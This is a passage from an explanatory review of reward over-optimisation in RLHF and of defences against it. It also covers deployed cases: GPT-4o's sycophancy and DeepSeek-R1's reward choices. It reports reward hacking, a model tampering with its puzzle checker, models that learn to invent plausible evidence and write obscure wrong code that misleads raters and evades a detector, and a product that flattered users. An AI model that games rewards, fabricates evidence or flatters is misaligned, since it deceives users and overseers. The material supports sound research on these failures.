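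The mean ranks the nonsense above the plain correct answer, while the other two rules rank the nonsense last. But the minimum also ranks the excellent answer below the plain one, because one model scores the excellent answer too low. All three rules rank the padded list first because all three models score it too high.

The rules are closely related. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a single effective reward for training under a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$ when the reward is uncertain. Its cautious version is

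$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

where the average runs over the possible rewards, for example the scores of an ensemble. If these are normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2$, the formula reduces to $\bar r-\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, so $\lambda=0.5$ corresponds to $\beta=1$. For a very large $\beta$ the formula gives the mean, and for a $\beta$ near zero it gives the minimum. The nonsense answer gets 0.67 at $\beta=1$ and 0.30 at $\beta=0.1$. A weaker KL penalty therefore calls for a more cautious rule.

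Coste and colleagues tested all three rules against a gold reward model. With best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 samples, the minimum and the penalised mean showed no over-optimisation, but the plain mean did when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With PPO, the minimum and the penalised mean reduced over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without a notable loss in the gold score. With a single reward model, the coefficient had to be 0.2.

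Disagreement between the reward models suggests why the cautious rules helped. With noisy labels, the variance of the models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean, but by only about 20 per cent when it trained on the penalised mean. The policy trained on the mean had evidently moved towards outputs that some models overrated. Ensembles of four or five models performed about equally well, and noticeably better than ensembles of three. The cautious rules still helped when each reward model was nearly as large as the policy.

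### Errors that all members share

The five reward models in each of these ensembles started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same labels, so they were likely to make similar mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested whether more varied ensembles do better in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times per task. The labels for summaries and chatbot replies came from people.

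The 25 reward models of each size had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. Yet when two models of the same size but different pretraining scored the same 16 outputs, their top-scoring outputs differed more than half the time. Held-out accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which outputs a reward model will score highly once a policy optimises it.

Eisenstein and colleagues measured how often a larger reward model scored the selected Reddit summary above one from the starting policy. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the rate was 85.3 per cent for a single model, 87.3 per cent for an ensemble with shared pretraining, and 90 per cent for one with separate pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the larger model's score sometimes fell while the training objective rose. This happened most with single reward models, and it happened with separately pretrained ensembles only at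 the smallest size.

The larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the smaller ones, so Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those comparisons, as a judge. Ensembles also did better than single reward models in PaLM 2's judgements, but these showed more over-optimisation than the larger reward model's scores.

They then looked for changes in the outputs that every member of an ensemble rewarded:

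- About 8 per cent of the chatbot replies in the human comparisons were lists, whether people had preferred them or not. After training, the share was roughly 50 per cent.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest sequence of characters they had in common with the post.
- When the reward measured only factual consistency, summaries of news articles became shorter and contained fewer numbers. A summary that claims less has less to get wrong.

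Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad training examples, but may underestimate it far from the training data, where all members extrapolate in the same way. Averaging five models cuts the variance of their independent errors to a fifth but leaves the errors they share unchanged.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) bounds the difference in expected reward between two trained policies by the distance between their reward functions on the starting policy's outputs. It uses this bound to derive how fast an ensemble average converges as members are added. But if the members share an error, the average converges to a reward that still contains that error.

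The minimum is also sensitive to constant offsets between the reward models, which can arise because Bradley–Terry training fixes only score differences. If one model's scores are all 5 points lower than the others', its score is always the minimum and the other models have no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small penalty that keeps the scores of each training pair centred on zero. They still found the minimum worse overall, though the cautious rules did slightly better than the mean with the smaller summarisation models.

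Coste and colleagues, using a gold model's labels, and Eisenstein and colleagues, using human labels, both found that ensembles beat single reward models. They disagree about whether ensembles can stop over-optimisation. Coste and colleagues trained for a fixed 3,000 steps, while Eisenstein and colleagues trained roughly to convergence at each strength of the KL penalty, which gave the policy more time to exploit errors that the ensemble members shared. The gold model may also have shared some of the ensembles' errors.

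### Averaging the weights

An ensemble of five reward models scores every output five times. To save computing resources, some versions share one network and train only separate output layers or separate LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), an earlier comparison found LoRA adapters more effective against over-optimisation than separate output layers.

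Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, avoid the extra scoring altogether. They fine-tune $M$ reward models and average their weights to get a single model:

$$\phi_{\text{WARM}}=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M\phi_i$$

If two reward models start from the same pretrained network, averaging their weights usually produces a model at least as accurate as the mean of their two accuracies. This property is called linear mode connectivity. Unrelated networks normally lack it, so averaging their weights would produce a useless network.

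Averaging the weights of several reward models can suppress errors more strongly than averaging their scores. Suppose a network computes a feature's contribution to the reward as the product of two weights. One of ten reward models memorises a wrong label by setting both weights to 1, while the other nine leave them at 0. Averaging the ten scores shrinks the contribution to 0.1. Averaging the weights first shrinks it to $0.1\times0.1=0.01$. A feature that all ten models learned keeps its full contribution of 1 under either method, whether it is useful or a flaw such as a preference for length.

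On summarisation, a policy trained with WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, beat one trained with a single reward model in 79.4 per cent of comparisons judged by an automatic preference oracle. In another test, the score from a control reward model stayed high for longer as the number of averaged models rose from two to ten, so averaging delayed the decline in that score but did not rule it out.

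The method requires several training runs but scores each output only once. The reward models must share their pretraining, so the method can't use the separately pretrained models that worked best for Eisenstein and colleagues. Ramé and colleagues add some variety by starting the reward models from different checkpoints of the same imitation run.

They also claim that averaging scores does not make a reward model more robust to wrong labels, because each member still memorises them. But Coste and colleagues found that ensembles brought larger gains with noisy labels than with clean ones. The first claim is about whether reward models memorise wrong labels, whereas Coste and colleagues measured the gold score of the selected outputs.

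### Separating length from quality

When the shared error is a known one, a developer can target it directly. *ODIN* (2024) trains a reward model with two outputs, a quality score $r^Q$ and a length score $r^L$. Their sum has to predict people's choices. With $L$ as the number of tokens, an extra term in the loss pushes the effect of length into $r^L$:

$$|\text{corr}(r^Q,L)|-\text{corr}(r^L,L)$$

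Another term keeps the weights of the two outputs at right angles to each other. Reinforcement learning then uses only $r^Q$.

The table compares ODIN with an ordinary reward model on the same human comparisons. People preferred the longer answer in about two thirds of them.

| | Ordinary reward model | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of reward and length (Kendall's τ) | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Overall accuracy | 70.1% | 69.2% |
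| Accuracy when people preferred the longer answer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy when people preferred the shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

The correlation with length almost disappears, but ODIN still gets more than half the pairs wrong when people preferred the shorter answer. Calculated from these figures, the share of pairs in which the longer answer is picked is about 73 per cent for ODIN, 78 per cent for the ordinary model and 66 per cent for people. The correlation covers answers to many different prompts, so it can be near zero even if ODIN still tends to score the longer of two answers to the same prompt higher.

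*ODIN* tests the effect on policies by comparing ones with the same average length. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with those of the untrained model. Above about 210 tokens, policies trained with ODIN always scored higher than those trained with the ordinary reward model, even though those policies had extra tuning, a length penalty and a cap on the reward. This held for PPO and for a version of REINFORCE. Eight students also compared answers to 60 prompts at each of three lengths, and preferred those from ODIN's policies at all three. The human sample is small, but few other defences have been tested with human judges at all.

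### When one bias replaces another

Removing one error from a reward model can make a policy exploit another. Suppose a reward model overrates both length and confidence. A padded answer has a true reward of 0.8 and a length bonus of 0.5, an overconfident answer has a true reward of 0.5 and a confidence bonus of 0.6, and a careful answer has a true reward of 0.9 and no bonus. The padded answer has the highest proxy reward, 1.3. If a correction removes exactly the length bonus, the overconfident answer scores highest, at 1.1, and the true reward of the top-scoring answer falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

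In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer, with four runs per setting. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model expressed more confidence and answered fewer factual questions correctly when it had to write out the answer. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

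*ODIN* found that a length penalty improved GPT-4's verdict on answers of a given length, though less than ODIN's own method did. The two results are compatible, because a judge that compares answers to open-ended prompts may fail to detect that a short, confident answer is wrong.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score on a fixed set of test outputs can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere or lowers the true reward. This holds even if the test uses the true reward, because the trained policy may produce outputs that the test set hardly contains. None of the 30 published works they examined on correcting biases in preference learning reported enough evidence to confirm success.

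### Compressing and attacking the reward model

Other defences don't require the developer to name the error in advance. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds an information bottleneck to the reward model. The model compresses each answer into a short random code and computes the reward from the code alone. It is trained to produce codes that predict people's choices, with a penalty for retaining other information about the answer. This should discard irrelevant details, such as an unusual phrase that occurred by chance in a few winning answers. Length is harder to remove this way because it helps to predict people's choices. Miao and colleagues also found that over-optimised answers tend to be outliers among the codes, which developers might use as a warning sign.

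Adversarial training is meant to expose a reward model's errors before the policy trained on it can exploit them. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) train a separate policy to find answers that the target reward model scores highly but other reward models do not. They add these answers to the training data as losing examples. Because the search depends on disagreement between reward models, it misses errors that all the models share, as an ensemble does, and so would miss the padded list from the earlier example. As with the hardened verifiers in mathematics, a new search may also find new weaknesses.

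### Limiting the reward

One simple defence is to cap the reward. In the earlier three-output example, the ordinary output has a reward of 0.5, the good one 1 and the flawed one 2, and the good output is initially 30 times as likely as the flawed one. A cap of 1 gives the good and flawed outputs the same reward, so training doesn't change their relative likelihood. As the KL penalty weakens, the true reward approaches 0.97 with this cap, whereas without a cap it peaks at 0.69 and then collapses. But a cap of 0.5 makes all rewards equal, so training doesn't change the policy, and with a cap of 1.5 the flawed output still comes to dominate as the penalty weakens.

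*ODIN* reports this sensitivity in practice. A suitable cap improved GPT-4's evaluations of outputs close in length to the starting policy's, but too low a cap hindered learning. The best value depended on other training settings.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replace the hard cap with a smooth curve:

$$r'(x,y)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-[r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\text{ref}})]\big)}$$

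This is the Bradley–Terry probability that a person prefers the output to a reference output $y_{\text{ref}}$. An improvement on a poor reference raises the reward quickly, while increasing an already extremely high score adds almost nothing. They report better results than competing methods on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges chatbot answers.

However, the curve keeps the outputs in the same order. If the reference is the ordinary output, the three rewards in the example become 0.50, 0.62 and 0.82. The best true reward at any $\beta$ rises only from 0.69 to 0.71, and the flawed output still dominates when the penalty is weak enough. Shaping helps more when the undeserved scores are far above the others.

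When a reward has several components, each may need its own limit. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) look for the value of each component beyond which increasing it no longer improves quality. During training, a multiplier adjusts each component's weight to keep that component's average near this value. The limits depend on how the components correlate, so a developer can't always find them one at a time. Finding them also requires an independent measure of quality, so the developer still faces the problem of choosing a judge.

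*IR³* (2026) proposes the same kind of control for known exploits. It splits the learned reward into a clean part and an exploitable part $R_{\text{hack}}$, and subtracts the exploitable part with a weight $\lambda$. In the standard form of such a rule, with step size $\eta$ and ceiling $\epsilon$,

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{hack}}]-\epsilon)\big)$$

The penalty grows while exploitation is above the ceiling and relaxes once it is below.

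A fixed penalty can be enough if a program can detect the exploit reliably. In the number puzzles of *Countdown-Code*, comparing files before and after an answer reveals any tampering with the checker. Several remedies kept cheating below 20 per cent in a Qwen model that had learned to cheat by imitating worked solutions, but only penalising tampering and removing cheating examples from the imitation data preserved the model's ability to solve the puzzles honestly. With the penalty, the model also cheated less on two sets of programming problems it had not trained on. Its cheating rate fell from 0.38 to 0.15 on one and from 0.14 to 0.03 on the other.

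### Restraining the policy

A stronger KL penalty is the most common defence. Gao and colleagues found that it worked much like stopping training early. *ODIN* describes a similar trade-off, in which a larger penalty prevented answers from growing too long but kept the policy close to its starting point and lowered the score GPT-4 gave. Tightening PPO's clipping range worked better in the same experiments, improving the score at a given length by around 2.5 points when the reward had no cap. Reusing older samples for more updates made the answers longer.

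Early stopping saves computation, but it needs an independent measure of quality and misses any improvement that would have come later in the run.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares policies trained with no restraint, with a KL penalty, with a KL penalty whose reference policy was periodically reset to the current one, and with gradient regularisation alone. Gradient regularisation penalises large gradients, which steers the policy towards parameters where small changes have little effect on the objective. It generally performed best, and its advantage over the other restraints was largest when the reward model was weak. With the strongest reward model, periodic resets did slightly better. The results support replacing the KL penalty with gradient regularisation in these settings, but they come from the group that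 proposed the replacement.

Another restraint is to keep imitating good answers. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, add a supervised loss to direct preference optimisation:

$$\text{loss}=\text{preference loss}-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{preferred}}\mid x)$$

Adding an imitation term to the objective raises the probability of answers that people preferred, which leaves less for answers outside the preference data. The term follows from a cautious objective in which an opponent chooses the least favourable reward function that still fits the data reasonably well. Imitation had a similar effect when added to ROUGE and BLEURT rewards. The quality of the imitated answers limits how well this defence works.

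### Updating the reward model during training

In the defences so far, the reward model is trained only on human judgements collected before the policy started training. Collecting new judgements on the current policy's outputs can correct errors that the policy has begun to exploit.

When new labels are collected during training, it is best to favour outputs whose reward is uncertain, whereas ensembles are generally used to discourage them. Wu and colleagues, who study penalties other than KL divergence, give the policy a bonus for such outputs in one algorithm. If the reward estimate is too high, the next comparisons lower it. They prove that the total loss over $T$ rounds grows only with the logarithm of $T$. Ignoring constants, going from 100 to 10,000 rounds doubles the total loss, so the average loss per round falls by a factor of 50. The proof assumes that the true reward is one of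 a finite set of candidates and that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, so it does not cover systematic errors by the raters.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated repeated rounds of labelling, reward modelling and policy training. Over-optimisation and the gains from each round both tended to shrink over successive rounds. Restarting each round from the original policy was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover if they had over-optimised early.

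R2M, the real-time reward model of Huang and colleagues, is updated without new human labels, which are expensive. It takes as input both the text and the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers from which the policy computes its next word. After each policy update, R2M scores several outputs for a prompt and is trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a preferred and a rejected example. This training changes only the output layer and the part that processes the hidden states.

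The table shows win rates according to automatic judges. All the policies were trained with RLOO, a variant of REINFORCE whose baseline for each output is the average reward of the other outputs for the same prompt.

| Reward model | Chat, adjusted for length (Llama 3, 8B) | Reddit summaries (Pythia, 2.8B) |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 22.9% | 42.3% |
| Fixed | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Given more preference data before training | 30.5% | 67.3% |
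| Output layer retrained on its own rankings | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |
| R2M with noise instead of hidden states | 25.4% | – |

The noise control suggests that the hidden states contain useful information. R2M's chat answers were shorter on average than those from the model trained with the fixed reward model, so greater length does not explain the gain. R2M required little extra time and memory.

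R2M gets no new information about what people want. If a flawed output scores highest in its group, the update treats it as the best and may raise its score further. Huang and colleagues report one encouraging sign, that the reward model's accuracy on held-out preference data rose from 72.3 to 78.6 per cent over the chat run with Llama. But they did not use a gold reward model or human judges to test whether the true reward eventually declines.

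They also credit part of the gain to a loss term meant to widen the gaps between scores in a group. As written, the formula standardises the scores first, so making every gap ten times as large does not change the term's value, and the term can alter only the relative sizes of the gaps. Removing it lowered the chat result from 34.5 to 32.3 per cent, so it seems to help, though perhaps for a different reason.

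### How the defences compare

| Defence | Error it addresses | Judge | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, shared pretraining | Errors that differ between training runs | Gold model; larger reward model; language model | Several reward models score every output |
| Ensemble, separate pretraining | As above, plus errors that differ between pretrained models | Larger reward model; language model | Several pretraining runs as well |
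| Weight averaging | Errors that differ between training runs, such as memorised labels | Control reward model; automatic oracle | Several reward-model training runs |
| Separate length score (ODIN) | Preference for length | GPT-4; eight students | One extra output in the reward model |
| Information bottleneck | Details unrelated to preference | Gold model; GPT-4 | A small addition to the reward model |
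| Adversarial training | Errors that an automatic search finds | Automatic judges | Training an attacking policy, then retraining |
| Capped or shaped reward | Extremely high scores | GPT-4; chat benchmark | Almost none, apart from tuning |
| Limits on components | Components pushed past their useful range | Automatic evaluation metric | Finding the limits |
| KL penalty or early stopping | Any error that grows with distance from the start | Gold model; GPT-4 | Lost improvement |
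| Supervised loss | High scores for answers outside the data | Chat benchmarks | Slightly more training |
| New labels | Errors on the current policy's outputs | Gold model | Repeated labelling |
| R2M | Changes in the policy's outputs | Chat and summary benchmarks | Small |

More than one group has found that ensembles outperform single reward models, with both synthetic and human labels, and that a strong KL penalty reduces over-optimisation but also limits improvement. For most other methods, the evidence comes mainly from the groups that proposed them.

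The comparisons from 2026 each cover a few related methods. *Gradient Regularization* compares restraints on the policy, *Countdown-Code* compares remedies for one kind of cheating, and Huang and colleagues compare ways to update a reward model. None of them compares ensembles, weight averaging, ODIN and reward shaping using the same policy, data and judge. The published gains can't be compared directly either, because one is a 79.4 per cent win rate against a policy trained on a single reward model and another is a 90 per cent win rate against an untrained policy.

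A fair comparison would also need to check each trained policy for new errors. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction with at least two starting policies, applying best-of-n selection or policy training to each, and reporting changes in length, confidence and flattery along with correctness.

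## Misled raters and deployed systems

Training can also exploit systematic errors made by human raters, whom researchers usually turn to when automatic judges might share a policy's errors. The evidence comes from an experiment in which raters had only a few minutes per answer, and from developers' reports about their own products.

### Raters with a few minutes per answer

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used two tasks whose answers they could check independently. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training on a reward learned from human judgements.) In the reading task, a language model with 7 billion parameters received a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two possible answers to a question, and argued for its choice. Three to five people working without a time limit had determined the correct answer.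 In the programming task, another model of the same size wrote Python programs, which counted as correct if they passed all of a problem's unit tests, 34 on average.

The researchers trained the models with PPO. For the reading task, they used two reward models in separate runs. One was trained on human judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two chatbot replies. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers set the reward to 1 if a program passed the problem's two simplest unit tests and 0 otherwise.

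New raters then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Raters earned more money for correct verdicts. In the table, a false positive is a wrong output that a rater accepted. False positives are counted only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

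| Reward in training | Rise in approval (points) | Rater error, before and after | False positives, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved more outputs after training, but correctness barely rose. In the first row, the raters were wrong more than half the time after training. If half of the model's answers were right both before and after training, and the false-positive rate was the same for all its wrong answers, the raters' $J$ fell from about 0.14 to −0.17. Training on their verdicts would then favour wrong answers.

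Raters used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540), so carelessness does not explain the result. The error rate rose for 71 to 90 per cent of raters, depending on the reward, so a few gullible raters do not explain it either. When Wen and colleagues trained models on the correct reward, correctness improved and wrong outputs misled raters far less often, so the flaws in the other rewards contributed to the result.

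The raters' comments and the outputs suggest how this happened. The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but at first the evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, it included plausible statistics, and the model's arguments contradicted themselves less often. After training, wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, which made them harder to read, so raters relied on their own tests. One wrong program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the problem's official tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent, but it was easier to read and its mistake was easy to find.

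An automatic detector that uses a model's internal activations did little better than chance at spotting bad programs from the model that Wen and colleagues trained. The detector had been almost perfect at spotting bad programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them.

### An error in the labels themselves

In the gold-model experiments of Gao and colleagues, the labels were correct by definition, and the proxy was wrong only because it had learned them imperfectly. Human labels can also contain the raters' systematic errors. A larger reward model trained on more labels predicts the raters' average judgement better, so it also reproduces these errors more faithfully.

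Suppose that 65 per cent of hurried raters accept a confidently argued wrong answer, and 55 per cent accept a correct answer that is harder to follow. A reward model that fits these ratings perfectly would score the wrong answer higher. Majority voting widens the gap, since a majority of three raters accepts the wrong answer 72 per cent of the time and the correct one 57 per cent. The reward models in an ensemble trained on these labels would all score the wrong answer higher.

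The programming task isolates this kind of error best, because its reward was a fixed rule, not a trained network. The rule's verdicts correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as two raters' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). The full set of unit tests correlated with the raters' verdicts at only 0.49. The rule was therefore a good model of how these people judge programs, yet training on it still produced wrong programs that they accepted.

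The reading task is less clear-cut because the people whose judgements trained its first reward model had no time limit. That model therefore did not learn from the hurried judgements that the policy later exploited, though it may have made errors of its own that happened to resemble them. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or the raters' skill, so their results do not show how much better raters would need to be.

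### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users of a product often have even less reason to check an answer than paid raters do. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because it had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. Accounts like OpenAI's show that reward errors reach real products. But the developers diagnosed the causes themselves, and OpenAI did not report repeating the training without the suspected reward as a control.

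OpenAI first explained the failure on 29 April in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, writing that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which led to supportive but insincere answers. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, explains that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. It also added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

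According to OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the same assessment, OpenAI said user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers.

A small example shows how changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user feedback gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If feedback has weight $w$ and the main signal has weight $1-w$, the totals are

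$$r_{\text{honest}}=0.8-0.3w,\qquad r_{\text{flattering}}=0.5+0.4w$$

At $w=0.3$ the honest answer scores 0.71 and the flattering answer scores 0.62. A change that raises $w$ to 0.4 leaves the honest answer ahead, by 0.68 to 0.66. If two such changes together raise $w$ to 0.5, the flattering answer leads by 0.70 to 0.65, and training favours flattery. OpenAI has not published the actual weights.

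The two accounts differ slightly about what was new. In the first, OpenAI described learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as part of its normal practice, while in the second it called the signal an addition. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the feedback differently. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, took the second account to mean that OpenAI had used such data as an additional reward for the first time. He considered any use of thumbs-up data risky.

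This feedback contains information, unlike the eBay star ratings, which had no measurable relation to translation quality. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The signal was useful on average but biased towards agreement, and training can exploit such a bias even when most ratings are sensible.

OpenAI's tests before the launch did not stop the update:

- Automated evaluations, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy.
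- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. However, the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, as some of the testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

OpenAI decided to launch because the results from users were positive, and later called this "the wrong call". The user trial was a weak check on the new reward because thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback is also one of OpenAI's measures in such trials. If users reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it in the trial too. Pombal and colleagues found the same problem with translation metrics, but here the shared error came from people. The expert testers' judgement was more independent.

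The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also announced that it would test for sycophancy before future launches and could block a launch because of a model's behaviour even if the user trial went well.

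### A reward that spread beyond its setting

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a more harmless quirk to a reward error. The company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175 per cent and "gremlin" by 52 per cent.

The first clue was that most mentions of goblins came from ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. It produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of goblins, so it mentioned them about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT did. OpenAI had trained this personality with a separate reward designed to encourage a playful and nerdy style.

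To check that reward, OpenAI compared outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, the reward scored the outputs with those words higher. This is a correlation, and outputs that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways, which the reward was meant to favour. However, the policy update makes every word of a high-scoring output more likely, including "goblin".

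OpenAI applied the reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by almost the same proportion without that prompt as with it. The same network produces both kinds of answer, so an update for one can change the other. OpenAI also used some of the models' outputs in later imitation training, which could pass the habit on to new models. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the imitation data for GPT-5.5, and identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit.

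OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. Although OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, the model mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI therefore added an instruction against mentioning them in Codex, its programming tool. The increase suggests that withdrawing a faulty reward may not be enough once its effects have entered the next model's training data. However, OpenAI did not report training a comparison model without the Nerdy reward, so it is uncertain how much of the habit the reward caused.

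### DeepSeek's choice of rewards

DeepSeek took a more cautious approach with R1, a language model for step-by-step reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, trained with GRPO using only rule-based rewards. These depended on whether the final answer to a mathematics problem was correct, whether programs passed test cases, and whether the reasoning appeared between the required tags. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

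DeepSeek used rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks and avoided neural reward models, including those that score individual steps of a solution. Its researchers had observed that policies exploit neural reward models during large-scale training. Retraining the reward models would also have required a lot of computation and complicated the process. The researchers did not publish a comparison between the two kinds of reward, so the success of R1-Zero, which was trained with the rules, shows that rules can work well at this scale, but not how much worse a neural reward model would have been.

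DeepSeek's rules also did not reward readable reasoning, and R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek therefore added a reward for the share of words in the target language. In a test on a smaller model, this kept the language consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but slightly lowered programming scores.

DeepSeek used reward models for writing and general conversation because it could not score them with rules. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by DeepSeek-V3, an earlier language model. DeepSeek had each pair judged four times, randomizing the order of the answers each time. It used only pairs with a clear difference in score and kept the lengths of preferred and rejected answers similar overall. These steps reduce random error and the effects of answer order and length, but any other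 bias in DeepSeek-V3's judgements would remain in the labels.

The main restraint was the short time spent training on the preference-based rewards. According to the peer-reviewed version of the report, by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), the last stage of reinforcement learning had 1,700 steps and used these rewards only in the final 400, because more steps with them might lead to reward hacking, the exploitation of reward errors. The usual restraints on the policy were weak. In the first stage, the KL coefficient was 0.001, a fortieth of the value in *DeepSeekMath*, and the clipping limit allowed probabilities to rise elevenfold in one batch. The last stage kept most of these settings.

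The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* includes a graph of a run in which the reward from the helpfulness model kept rising while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a site for programming competitions, declined. The researchers attribute this to biases or inaccuracies in the reward model. The graph does not establish that cause. The helpfulness model was never meant to measure programming skill, so the policy could have become more helpful in conversation while losing some of its programming ability. The researchers would have needed an independent measure of helpfulness during the run to distinguish between these explanations.

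The finished R1 shows that a short period of training on preferences need not have this cost. Its Codeforces rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029 over the last stage, although most of that stage used only the other rewards. Its score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark judged by a language model, rose from 75.6 to 92.3, but that gain is hard to interpret because DeepSeek had used Arena-Hard's prompt format to collect the labels for its helpfulness model. Human votes are more independent evidence, and in January 2025 R1 shared first place on Chatbot Arena in a ranking that corrects for style, including answer length and formatting. However, these votes are the same kind of quick judgement that Wen and colleagues used to train one of their reward models.

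Guo and colleagues list reward hacking among the unsolved problems of their method. For tasks without a reliable reward, such as writing, they used human annotation to create supervised examples and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps. They consider longer training on such tasks an open challenge until someone builds a more robust reward model.
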